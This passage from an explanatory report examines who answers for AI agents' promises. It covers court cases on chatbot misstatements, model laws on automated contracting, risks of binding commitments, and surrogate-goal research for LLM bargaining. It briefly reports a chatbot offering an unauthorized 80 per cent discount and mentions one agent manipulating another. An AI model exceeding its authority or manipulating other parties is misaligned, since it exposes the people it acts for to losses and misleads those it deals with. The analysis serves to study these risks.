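The second option raises privacy problems, since people sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could keep the owner's name and reveal it only when needed, such as for legal action. But thieves can steal IDs, and certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues describe a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and cite research that found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

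### Who answers for an agent in court

In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had written.

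In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in Moffatt's favour. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The order came 15 months after the flights and was worth much more than the $200 coupon Air Canada had offered as a goodwill gesture.

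The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that his reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Rivers didn't find that the chatbot had made a binding contract. The reasoning suits false statements about an existing policy better than an agent's promise to do something later, because the promise may have been accurate when the agent made it.

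A German court has since taken a similar view, according to DLA Piper (2026). It held two doctors responsible for false claims by their company's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal. DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court decided that the offer didn't express any legal intent and that the developer wasn't liable. The facts also differed, since Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refunds to a customer, while the Chinese user had asked about a campus the developer didn't run.

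An AI agent's promise might also form a contract. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a chatbot that gave a customer a code for 80 per cent off, although the business hadn't authorized it to offer discounts. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, but a court might still hold a business to such an offer under the rule of apparent authority, which applies when the business has given a customer good reason to believe that an agent can act for it.

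The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), covers agreements made by software. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who is responsible for an automated system's actions. If they haven't, it attributes the actions to the person who uses the system, and that person can't escape responsibility merely because the outcome was unexpected. The UN Information Service (2024) describes the text as a framework for international contracts, including those that machines make with each other. A model law is a template, so it has no legal force until a country enacts it.

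Standard terms for such contracts are still in preparation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft for businesses, and the European Law Institute had not approved it as of May 2026. In 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumers.

If a rule like Article 7 covered private sales, the pickup that Muse arranged in Toronto would probably count as Robb's agreement, not Meta's. The buyer would know to hold Robb responsible, even though Robb says he didn't know about the deal. The rule would give Meta a reason to improve Muse only if users like Robb could pass their losses on to Meta or switched to a competitor.

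### When binding promises do harm

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a hacker who encrypts a victim's files. The victim is more likely to pay if the hacker can guarantee to restore the files afterwards.

Commitments can also help one side take most of the gains from cooperation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an arms race and compares it to two drivers heading towards each other. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash.

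The same can happen with programs that read each other. Suppose Ana's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time with a partner who always cooperates, and defects against everyone else. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, Ben earns 0.2 points by always cooperating and at most 0 by doing anything else, so he cooperates and Ana earns 1.4. If Ben submits the same program as Ana, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and Ana and Ben each get 0.

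Binding commitments are also hard to correct. An override makes mistakes easier to correct but can make a commitment less credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders couldn't order one, was a credible deterrent partly because people would have had little chance to stop it.

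The same work proposes keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, limiting what agents may commit to, and developing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. It also favours reputation over binding devices where possible. Someone can build a reputation for carrying out threats too, but they must actually carry them out, bear the resulting losses, and escape punishment.

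Chan and colleagues suggest ways to undo an agent's actions, for example when an independent party finds that one agent manipulated another. But owners who can easily reverse a deal have less reason to supervise their agents.

Another limit would be a cap on the penalty. In the commitment models, proposers did little better once the penalty was well above its threshold, so an agreement needn't be unbreakable to support cooperation. With a cap, an owner who discovers that keeping the agreement would do serious harm could pay the penalty and stop. Requiring everyone's consent would also help, as in the game Zhu and colleagues designed, where agents refused plans that would hurt them. This prevents an agent from using the device to make a one-sided threat, although someone could still obtain consent by making a threat elsewhere.

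*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) aims to make threats less harmful. In its example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob could instruct his AI agent to take a threat to burn the $100 as seriously as the advertising threat. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses to give in and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

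Bob's agent is meant to respond to Alice's threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. In tests on 101 scenarios, simply telling a language model to do this worked poorly. Having the model translate the threat into an ordinary one and then answer that in a separate conversation worked much better. However, the method doesn't make Alice less likely to get her way, and she has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money. Bob therefore needs a credible commitment of his own.

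### What an ordinary person could check

A deposit is the easiest device for a customer to check, provided that a company the customer already trusts holds the money and explains in plain language when it will pay out. Ratings are easy to read, but they are useful only if they follow the owner from one account to the next. A customer can often find out which company runs a chatbot, but may not be able to tell who is behind a stranger's personal agent.

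Anyone can look up a software contract on a public blockchain, but most people can't tell whether its code does what the other side says. They could ask their own AI agent to check it, but they would then depend on that agent's accuracy and loyalty. With programs that read each other's code, a person would also have to know which program is actually running, and usually only the computer's operator can confirm that.

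Customers need no technical knowledge to hold a company legally responsible, although suing takes time. They may also be able to complain to a regulator. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Katie Hass, who directs Utah's consumer protection division, says that "the chatbot did it" won't excuse deceptive practices in the state. Whether they sue or complain, customers need evidence of what the agent told them. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which Rivers quoted in the decision.
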